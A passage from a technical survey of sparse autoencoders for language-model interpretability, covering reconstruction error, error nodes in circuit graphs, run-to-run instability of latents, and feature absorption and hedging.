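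Superposition may make the regression count missing features as nonlinear error. In the earlier example of three features represented by vectors 120° apart in a plane, if an SAE has learned two of them and missed the third, its error consists entirely of the unlearned feature. But a linear map that gives zero along both learned directions gives zero everywhere in the plane, so when the features vary in strength, the regression has to count some of this error as nonlinear. Engels and colleagues acknowledge more generally that unless the missing features have a separate subspace, the nonlinear error is only an upper limit on the SAE's mistakes. The constant size of the nonlinear error is better evidence that it isn't mainly missing features, because a wider SAE should have learned some of them.

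They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE, chosen because the two parts were about the same size. The new SAEs explained 46% of the variance in the linear error and 41% in the nonlinear error. Latents from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are small for two supposedly distinct kinds of error. The nonlinear error also has some structure, since it would be hard to train an SAE to explain 41% of the variance in noise spread evenly over thousands of dimensions.

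The error also affects the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added one part of the error back to the reconstruction and replaced the model's activations with the sum, each part undid the rise in loss roughly in proportion to its size. The linear part may have undone slightly more than its share.

Most of the nonlinear error doesn't seem to come from the SAE's simple encoder. A slower search for the best latents, using the same dictionary and the same number of active latents, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAEs trained on the preceding layer's outputs helped a little more, each predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error.

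Narrowing the training data seems to remove a larger fraction of the linear error than of the nonlinear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs for Gemma 2 9B that were trained only on clinical text had smaller errors on that text than general-purpose SAEs, and that a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. One would expect this if the linear error includes features that a general dictionary has no room for.

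### Curved surfaces

Zaher and colleagues propose that the floor comes partly from the shape of the activations. If activations lie on a curved surface, a sum of a few fixed directions can match the surface only locally. For example, the gap between a circle of radius 1 and a line touching it is about 0.02 at a distance of 0.2 from the point of contact, and about 0.08 at 0.4. The gap grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a linear function of the activation can't predict it, and it would show up as nonlinear error.

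A surface with d dimensions can bend into as many as d(d + 1)/2 further directions. Zaher and colleagues put d between about 15 and 26 at the layers where they could estimate a floor. Even when d is 15, the surface can extend into as many as 15 + 120 = 135 directions, more than an SAE with 50 active latents can cover at once.

One study compared 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It measured curvature by taking each activation's nearest neighbours and checking how much worse a flat fit became when the group grew from 30 neighbours to 200. In the 9B model, this measure alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how fast the error falls as dictionaries grow. Geometry also predicted this rate in held-out blocks of layers better than any curve based on depth alone.

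That result concerns the rate of improvement. The evidence about the floor itself is much thinner, and Zaher and colleagues call it "suggestive". They could estimate a floor at only six layers, three in each model, because most layers have SAEs of only two widths. In both models, the layers with more curvature and more dimensions had higher floors, as predicted. This order would occur by chance one time in six in a single model and one time in 36 in both. Curvature and dimension also rank these layers identically, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Incomplete training is another possible cause, because the widest Gemma Scope SAEs, which matter most for estimating a floor, were the furthest from convergence.

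Their experiment on artificial data is better controlled. They built 150 surfaces in a 128-dimensional space, varying the number of dimensions and the curvature independently, and trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents on each. For surfaces of at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width. Curvature alone accounted for 51% of the variation in the error at the largest width, and dimension for 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat surfaces almost perfectly. Curvature can therefore leave an error that persists over a sixteenfold increase in width, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of a language model's error floor has this cause.

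An appendix to the same paper argues that the curvature error would survive even an infinite dictionary. That can't be right in general, because one latent per activation is enough for perfect reconstruction. The main text leaves the question open. The error would also seem to have a floor if it fell slowly enough as the dictionary grew. If each latent covered one small patch of a d-dimensional surface, halving the width of the patches would take 2ᵈ times as many latents, or about 33,000 times as many for d = 15.

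### Error nodes

Researchers who use latents to explain a model's behaviour also have to include the SAE error in their explanation, whatever it consists of. In circuit analysis, they trace how latents affect one another and the output, and draw the result as a graph. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) established this approach for SAEs and represented the error separately from the latents, as later work also does. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds the error to the circuit as a node if its estimated effect is large enough.

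Much recent circuit work uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reconstruct the output of an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained one with 10 million latents on an 18-layer model, using squared error plus a sparsity penalty. Its normalised error was about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were easy for it.

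To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a fixed vector called an error node. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. The modified model then gives exactly the original output. Error nodes affect later nodes but have no inputs, so the graph can't show what produced them.

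The exact match holds for any transcoder or SAE, however bad. Take an SAE with no latents, which always outputs its offset b_dec. Its error is x − b_dec, and adding the two gives

b_dec + (x − b_dec) = x

The graph explains nothing, because the error node holds everything that varies between tokens. The model's predictions are still unchanged, and the graph still includes every part of the activation.

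The modified model can differ from the original when the input changes, because the error node keeps its old value. Suppose an MLP doubles its input and a transcoder has learned to multiply it by 1.5. For an input of 4, the true output is 8, the reconstruction is 6 and the error node holds 2. If a researcher then sets the input to 0, the real MLP outputs 0 but the modified model outputs 2. If the transcoder had no latents and no offset, the error node would hold 8 and the modified model would output 8 for any input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that such a model behaves like the original only on the input it was built for.

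### How much of the behaviour error nodes carry

Ameisen and colleagues measure the contribution of error nodes with two scores. Completeness is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by how much each node matters for the output. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes.

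Replacement is the stricter measure because losses compound along a path. If every node gets 80% of its influence from non-error nodes, a path with two such steps retains 64% and one with four retains 41%. In a representative graph from the 10-million-latent cross-layer transcoder, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which makes paths longer, completeness was 0.78 but replacement was 0.37. Error nodes were the source of 39% of the influence in the first graph and 63% in the second. Both scores use the absolute size of each effect, so effects that cancel still count in full.

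A study a year and a half later found similar shares in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged the scores over 100 prompts. They compared four ways of choosing the active latents, including Per-Layer TopK, which keeps 10 in each of the 36 layers, and Cross-Layer TopK, which keeps the best 360 across all layers.

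| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | FVU | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |

Error nodes contributed 38% to 42% of the influence on the output. The JumpReLU transcoder had the highest reconstruction error but came second on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents, which gives influence more paths through the graph.

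A high score doesn't require units that anyone can interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from a model's own neurons. When all the neurons are included, the replacement score is 1.0 because they reproduce the MLP's output exactly. Scores also depend on the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that both scores rise as conversations get longer, for reasons that are still unclear.

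The method can also fail completely on some prompts without the average showing it. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a scrambled-letter request for password-stealing malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text.

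## Do equally good reconstructions contain the same latents?

A circuit graph includes particular latents, so an explanation built on it needs a reason to prefer those latents to others. Reconstruction error can't fully justify that choice, because it depends only on the sum the decoder produces, and many different sets of latents can produce the same sum.

### Rotating the latents

The simplest case is an autoencoder with no activation function and no offsets, whose decoder W has perpendicular columns of length 1. Its latents are z = Wᵀx and its reconstruction is Wz = WWᵀx. Now replace W with WQ, where Q is any rotation, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The latents become Qᵀz, but the reconstruction is

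WQQᵀWᵀx = WWᵀx

which is the same vector as before, for every activation. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, use this argument to explain how an autoencoder can reconstruct well after its individual latents have stopped being useful.

Suppose the original latents have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and Q turns them by about 37°, to (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). For the activation (5, 0), the original latents are 5 and 0, and the rotated ones are 4 and −3. Both give the right answer, since

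4 × (0.8, 0.6) − 3 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (5, 0)

For the activation (0, 5), the original latents have values 0 and 5, and the rotated ones have values 3 and 4. If the first axis stood for French and the second for questions, each original latent would respond to one of these features, and each rotated latent would respond to both.

The rotation loses no information, because a classifier can recover the first coordinate on every token by weighting the two rotated latents by 0.8 and −0.6. A classifier limited to one latent does worse.

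Gupte and colleagues saw this pattern in practice. They trained Pythia-160M for five generations, each time on text generated by its previous version, and fine-tuned the SAE on each new generation. They also trained a control on real text. Fine-tuning largely restored the reconstruction, and classifiers that used all the latents also recovered, but those that used only the top few remained worse than in the control. A rotation would have this effect, but other changes could too. The results for Gemma-2-2B varied by layer.

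### What sparsity adds

Sparsity rules out most rotations. In the example, the original latents use one nonzero value per token and the rotated ones use two. The sum of the absolute values also rises from 5 to 7, so an L1 penalty would rule out the rotation too. Only rotations by multiples of 90° keep one latent active per token, and they just reorder the latents or flip their signs.

This works because each token in the example contains only one of the two features. If every token contained both, in varying amounts, nearly every rotation would use two latents per token, so L0 could not be used to choose between them. Whether sparsity determines the dictionary therefore depends on the data.

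Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which exact reconstructions must contain the same latents. They assume that a matrix A with m columns generated the data, and that each data point combines at most k of those columns. A must satisfy the spark condition, which requires every set of 2k columns to be linearly independent, so that two different codes with at most k nonzero entries never produce the same data point. The data must also include enough samples of every combination of k columns, and k + 1 random samples of each are enough with probability 1. Then any other dictionary with m columns that reconstructs all the data exactly, using at most k columns per data point, is the same as A except for the order and scale of its columns.

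The case k = 2 shows why. Data points that combine features 1 and 2 lie in a plane, and with enough of them, a rival dictionary must have two columns that span the same plane. Points that combine features 1 and 3 lie in another plane. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1, so the rival dictionary must contain that direction. If feature 1 never appears without feature 2, there is no second plane, and the data don't determine feature 1's direction within the first.

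Hillar and Sommer require perfect reconstruction. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) allows a small error on each data point, and shows that the recovered directions are then wrong by at most a constant times that error. It also requires far fewer combinations of features, as few as m, provided that the combinations containing any given feature have no other feature in common.

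### Which conditions are doubtful for language models

Both theorems require more samples than anyone could collect. The required number grows with the number of possible combinations of active latents, which is about 10¹⁸⁰ for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so far fewer samples of real data might determine the dictionary, though the theorems don't guarantee it.

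Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee also requires a limit on the size of the dictionary. If their proof can rely on two combinations per feature, and the dictionary is 10% too large, the guarantee covers 90% of the features. If the proof has to rely on eleven combinations per feature, a dictionary 10% too large has no guarantee. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and SAE developers choose the dictionary size mostly by budget.

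Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) raise further doubts in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. ReLU and TopK latents can't be negative, so trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. Two exactly opposite columns are linearly dependent, which breaks the spark condition. The theory also concerns the best possible sparse code for each activation, which an SAE's one-step encoder may not find.

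Checking the spark condition directly is NP-hard. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a proof that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error would satisfy the condition, but no SAE trained on a language model has zero error.

The most serious problem is probably how features occur together. Nelson and colleagues assume that two tokens can share any one feature and no others, and that any two features can appear on separate tokens that have no features in common. A single feature active on every token would violate both assumptions. So would a feature for poodles that never appears without a feature for dogs, and such pairs are common in language.

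Even when the dictionary is fixed, the latents' values may not be uniquely determined. For example, suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each token can use two latents. The activation (1.6, 0.8) is 1.6 times the first direction plus 0.8 times the second. It is also the first direction plus the third. Both codes have zero error, but they use different pairs of latents. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on a positive share of inputs.

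They propose a weaker condition that researchers can measure, which is that the decoder should roughly preserve the length of the code for combinations of latents that occur in the data. They report that learned dictionaries approximately satisfy it, and that a modified TopK SAE, which allows negative values, reconstructs better and varies less between runs. They judge success by whether runs agree, which they call a prerequisite for finding the true features, but several runs can agree on the wrong features.

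### One latent for every activation

Sparsity also stops being informative if the dictionary can grow without limit. In the extreme case, every activation has its own latent, and a one-step encoder is enough to pick the right one. If every activation has length 1, its dot product is 1 with its own direction and less with any other, so the encoder can simply keep the largest value. This gives the lowest possible error and L0, even though the dictionary only lists the data.

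Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide TopK SAE with their starting weights would be optimal before any training. Garfinkle and Hillar limit the dictionary's size to exclude the same trivial solution.

Dictionaries of ordinary size can move part of the way towards this limit. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, an SAE that uses one latent per token explains 82% of the variance with 4 evenly spaced directions, 95% with 8, and 98.7% with 16. The circle has no preferred directions, so the wider dictionaries only cut it into smaller pieces. A drop in error between two widths therefore doesn't show that the wider SAE has better latents, even at the same L0.

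### What wider dictionaries learn

Language models do have structure, so widening a dictionary has mixed effects. One is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three latents in a larger SAE. One responded to letters, another to digits, and the third to encoded ASCII text. Both dictionaries can be reasonable descriptions at different levels of detail, but then the number of "base64 features" depends on the dictionary's width.

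Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small. The squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the number of latents grew, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. To find out what the extra latents did, they moved latents from one SAE into the next smaller one, a method they call stitching.

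Adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one usually reduced the error if the latent's direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues call these latents novel. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. The smaller SAE's squared error was higher than the larger one's by 0.48 on tokens where that latent was inactive and by 0.77 where it was active. So, unlike in the circle example, part of the lower error at larger widths comes from information that the smaller dictionary lacked.

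Adding a latent from the larger SAE that closely resembled one in the smaller SAE usually increased the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice. Leask and colleagues had to remove the similar latent from the smaller SAE and put the new one in its place. Some latents from the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, which suggested that the larger SAE had merged features as well as split them, as with the latents for "red square" and "blue circle" described earlier.

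"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents can be split into smaller parts by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the size of the meta-SAE.

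The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its decompositions leave out nearly half of what distinguishes the larger SAE's latents. They also don't show that the language model builds "Einstein" out of those parts. The experiments do show that no width in this range gave a complete list of indivisible units, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing a width to suit the task.

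### Changing only the random seed

Differences between runs with the same width, data and settings are harder to dismiss than differences between widths, which might just mean that one width is right and the others are wrong.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

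Adding more runs slowly reduced the share of unmatched latents. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and did something else. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same latent.

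Wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, although both normally lower the error. Longer training increased the overlap. Overlap was higher among SAEs with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the loss having many local minima. If they are right, the uniqueness theorems could be true and still not apply to the trained dictionaries, because the theorems describe dictionaries that fit the data as well as possible, and training may stop at one that doesn't. The best dictionary could therefore be unique even though ordinary training on squared error produces different dictionaries from different seeds.

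SAEs that start from the same weights can also look more alike than SAEs from independent runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which probably made it easier for an earlier study to match latents across layers.

### Similar scores from less data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. The results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B were:

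| Training activations | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million activations and closer still at 25 million. The dictionary was still changing when the score levelled off, so stopping training then would have missed the later changes.

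The contrast is partly due to how Ghosh and colleagues score reconstruction. They use loss recovered, which is high for almost any SAE. In one of their ReLU SAEs, it rose from 99.3% after 5 million activations to 99.5% after 500 million, which cut the remaining shortfall from 0.7% to 0.5%. A stricter measure might have kept improving for longer.

The strict matches also understate the similarity between the dictionaries. After 5 million activations, matching by encoder and matching by decoder already gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, although the average cosine between paired decoder directions was only 0.45. Many latents seem to be converging. But the two runs may have started from the same weights, because in two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be a remarkable coincidence otherwise.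 If they did, fully independent runs would probably agree less.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, SAEs trained on all of it and on a fixed fraction of it converge to the same latents. The proof assumes that training finds the optimum. It also assumes that all optimal SAEs have the same latents apart from their order, which is the claim in doubt.

### Do different runs share a subspace?

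Defenders of SAEs can reply that unmatched latents are different axes for the same region, as in the rotation example. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights, and counted how often each latent's decoder direction reappeared with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents, which they call stable, recurred in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10%, which they call unstable, recurred in at most 5%.

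The unstable latents mattered less. Removing them hurt both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable latents, a ratio meant to allow for how rarely unstable latents fire. They tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words. (The latents that rebuild a single dominant direction are an exception, since Delisle and Tan found that they vary between runs but rank as highly important.)

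As a group, the unstable latents also looked alike across runs. Directions that summarised the unstable latents of one run also described those of another well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run worked almost as well in another.

Gerasimov and colleagues then built synthetic data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs found the region they shared. The spark condition predicts this difficulty, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

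In GPT-2, however, the shared region is large. By one measure, the unstable latents effectively fill 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some overlap between runs is guaranteed. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results show one way instability can arise, but don't prove that every unstable latent arises that way.

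If the reply is right, SAEs still work for any use that depends on many latents together. A classifier that reads all of them, or an experiment that removes a whole subspace, would give similar results with another seed. But the reply doesn't support claims about one unstable latent, such as that the model has a feature for Supreme Court citations or that a certain node in a circuit causes an answer. A shared subspace doesn't show that two SAEs found the same latents, since the rotated latents also span the same plane.

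Nor does a lower error make individual latents more reproducible. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for SAEs with 16,384 latents.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

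Among the TopK SAEs, those with lower error had fewer stable latents. The SAEs in the last two rows have the same explained variance, but the TopK SAE has three times as many unstable latents as the other. The ReLU SAE is the most reproducible and has the highest error. Its L1 penalty biases every run in the same way, so its latents could recur because of the penalty rather than because the model uses them.

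In the main TopK setting, more training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Pooling latents from several runs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. However, this method requires training several SAEs to get one. The further training also made some of the chosen latents less reproducible, which suggests that less reproducible directions help lower the error.

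## Can squared error prefer wrong latents to right ones?

Training runs with similar squared errors can produce different latents, and a wrong dictionary can even have a lower error than the correct one. This can happen when an SAE has too few latents, or may use too few at once, and the wrong dictionary blends features together.

Suppose a model has two features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1). The first is present on every token and the second on half of them, so half the activations are (1, 0) and half are (1, 1). An SAE has two latents, may use one per token, and has no offset b_dec. (An offset of (1, 0) could represent f₁ without using a latent, because f₁ never changes.)

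The correct dictionary contains f₁ and f₂. It reconstructs (1, 0) exactly, but on (1, 1) it has to leave out one of the two features, so its squared error is 1 there and 0.5 on average. A dictionary containing (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 has one latent for each activation, so its error is 0. Squared error therefore favours the second dictionary, even though it has no latent for f₂ alone and its latent for f₁ is off on half the tokens where f₁ is present.

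If the SAE is allowed to use two latents on some tokens, the correct dictionary also has zero error. It uses 1.5 latents per token on average, while the wrong one still uses 1, so any rule that rewards a lower L0 favours the wrong one. An L1 penalty also favours the wrong one, because on (1, 1) the latent values add up to 2 with the correct dictionary and to √2, about 1.41, with the wrong one.

If the SAE has only one latent, pointing it along f₁ gives a mean error of 0.5. The direction with the lowest mean error is about (0.85, 0.53), which matches neither feature. Its error is 0.28 on (1, 0) and 0.11 on (1, 1), an average of 0.19.

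### Absorption

The dictionary containing (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 is an example of feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe in *A is for Absorption*. Absorption can happen when a specific feature occurs only with a more general one. The latent for the specific feature also takes on the general feature's direction, and the general latent stops firing on tokens where the specific feature occurs.

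Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in a Gemma Scope SAE for an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on most tokens that start with S, but on "short", a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that a simple classifier had learned for "starts with S". That was about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the main latent did.

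They then prompted the model for the word's first letter. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S. Once they had deleted the latent's component along the classifier's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was using the "starts with S" information, but the SAE had stored it in a latent that seems to be about one word. Someone who looked only at examples where the main latent fires would not notice the gap.

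Absorption also appeared in synthetic data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one's latent. It still reconstructed the data perfectly, so reconstruction error could not reveal the problem. Chanin and colleagues report absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

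### Hedging

The single latent at (0.85, 0.53) is an example of feature hedging, a term from *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). An SAE hedges when it has no separate latent for a feature and mixes some of that feature into the latents for correlated features. Squared error causes this because it penalizes one large error more than several small errors with the same total.

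| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Sparsity rule | Squared error |
| Features affected | One occurs only when the other does | Any correlated features |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Gets worse with | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |
| Effect on a latent | Encoder and decoder differ | Encoder and decoder change alike |

Changing the width therefore exchanges one problem for the other.

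The two-feature example depends on leaving out the offset, but hedging also occurs in SAEs with an offset. Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs with offsets on two perpendicular features, the first more common than the second. When the features were independent, the latent matched the first exactly, and the offset included the second at a strength of 0.2, equal to that feature's frequency. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent mixed the two, and its cosine with the second was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. When the second feature tended to occur without the first, the latent included a negative amount of the second.

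A stronger L1 penalty removed the blending only when the features were weakly and positively correlated. In that case, blending makes the latent fire on extra tokens, which the penalty discourages. In the other cases, blending doesn't make the latent fire more often, so the penalty has no effect on it.

For language models, Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training both the original and the enlarged SAE on the same text. If an old latent had been carrying part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how much the old decoder directions had changed along the new ones, then subtracted the change along random directions.

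On Gemma-2-2B, the score was far higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536. L0 mattered much less than width. In one case, a new latent fired on style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used for linking style sheets.

The large scores at small widths are good evidence of hedging. The small remaining score at 65,536 latents is weaker evidence, because random directions are an easy baseline to beat. Trained latents and changes to the old latents both tend to lie in directions where activations vary, so they would overlap somewhat even without hedging.

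### When too few latents may be active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that hedging also occurs in SAEs with one latent for every feature, if L0 is too low. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on synthetic data, where they could count the features present in each input. They call the average count the "true L0".

Their smaller dataset had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five features correctly. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for those four features each also contained some of the feature correlated with them all. This SAE started from the correct dictionary, so training moved it away from the right answer.

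When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlation negative, the four latents took on a negative amount of the shared feature. The blending grew as the correlation became stronger or L0 fell further, and at an L0 below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. Negative correlations are common in language. They give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", which makes no sense.

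The larger dataset had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At L0 11, the SAE learned every feature. At 18, it blended some features but still had many correct latents. At 5, blending affected every latent, and the latents for common features were the worst.

To test whether squared error was responsible, they built an SAE from the 50 correct directions and limited it to the same L0 of 5. On 100,000 new samples, this ground-truth SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88. The trained SAE, with its incorrect latents, had an error of 2.73, which is 44% lower.

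### Why training moves away from the correct dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of squared error. Some small change to it lowers the error, so gradient descent would not stay there.

The two-feature example shows why. Tilt the f₁ latent slightly towards f₂, so that its direction is (1, ε) divided by √(1 + ε²). The errors on the two kinds of token become

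error on (1, 0) = ε² ÷ (1 + ε²)

error on (1, 1) = (1 − ε)² ÷ (1 + ε²)

For a small tilt ε, the first error rises by about ε², while the second falls by about 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the first rises from 0 to about 0.01 and the second falls from 1 to about 0.80, so the mean drops from 0.5 to about 0.41. The mean keeps falling until ε is about 0.62, where the direction is again (0.85, 0.53).

The general proof uses the same calculation for any number of perpendicular features, provided that on some inputs one latent fires while TopK leaves out another feature that is present. Tilting the active latent towards the missing feature lowers the error on those inputs in proportion to the tilt and raises it on all other inputs in proportion to the tilt's square. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the total error.

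The proof assumes that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder and that the SAE has no offsets. Under these assumptions, it predicts a positive blend for any two features that ever occur together, even if they are independent or negatively correlated. But the trained SAEs showed no blending for independent features and negative blending for negatively correlated ones. Offsets probably explain the difference. Once an offset supplies the average amount of a missing feature, a latent can reduce the error further only if that feature is more or less common than average when the latent fires. The theorem therefore proves that squared error can push an SAE away from the correct dictionary, but it doesn't predict the direction of the push in a normal SAE.

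### What this means for sparsity–reconstruction plots

Papers that introduce a new SAE design usually plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the design that reconstructs better at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made this plot for their 50-feature data to compare trained SAEs with the ground-truth SAE. Below the true L0 of 11, the trained SAEs explained more of the variance at every point, so a researcher using the plot would have rejected the ground-truth SAE. At L0 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance, although their latents bore little resemblance to the features.

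The ground-truth SAE is bound to do badly below an L0 of 11 because it has to leave out features that are present. An SAE trained at an L0 that low is a better compressor, but better compression isn't evidence of better latents. At the true L0, the correct dictionary has enough active latents for all the features that are present, so it doesn't have to leave any out. But nobody knows the true L0 for a language model.

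Squared error is also a poor guide to the correct latents when L0 is too high. If the SAE in the two-feature example can use two latents on every input, any two directions with both activations between them give zero error, so the correct pair is only one of many such pairs.

### Looking for the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a test that averages the absolute cosine similarity over every pair of decoder directions, without using reconstruction error. If several latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike and the average rises. In the two-feature example, the correct directions have a cosine of 0, while (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 have a cosine of 0.71. On the 50-feature data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

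They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens and many values of L0. For layer 5, the average similarity rose sharply at low L0 and levelled off at around 200. The SAEs also detected known concepts best at about that L0, on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. A layer of Llama-3.2-1B gave a similar result. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so on this evidence much of the field has been using too few active latents.

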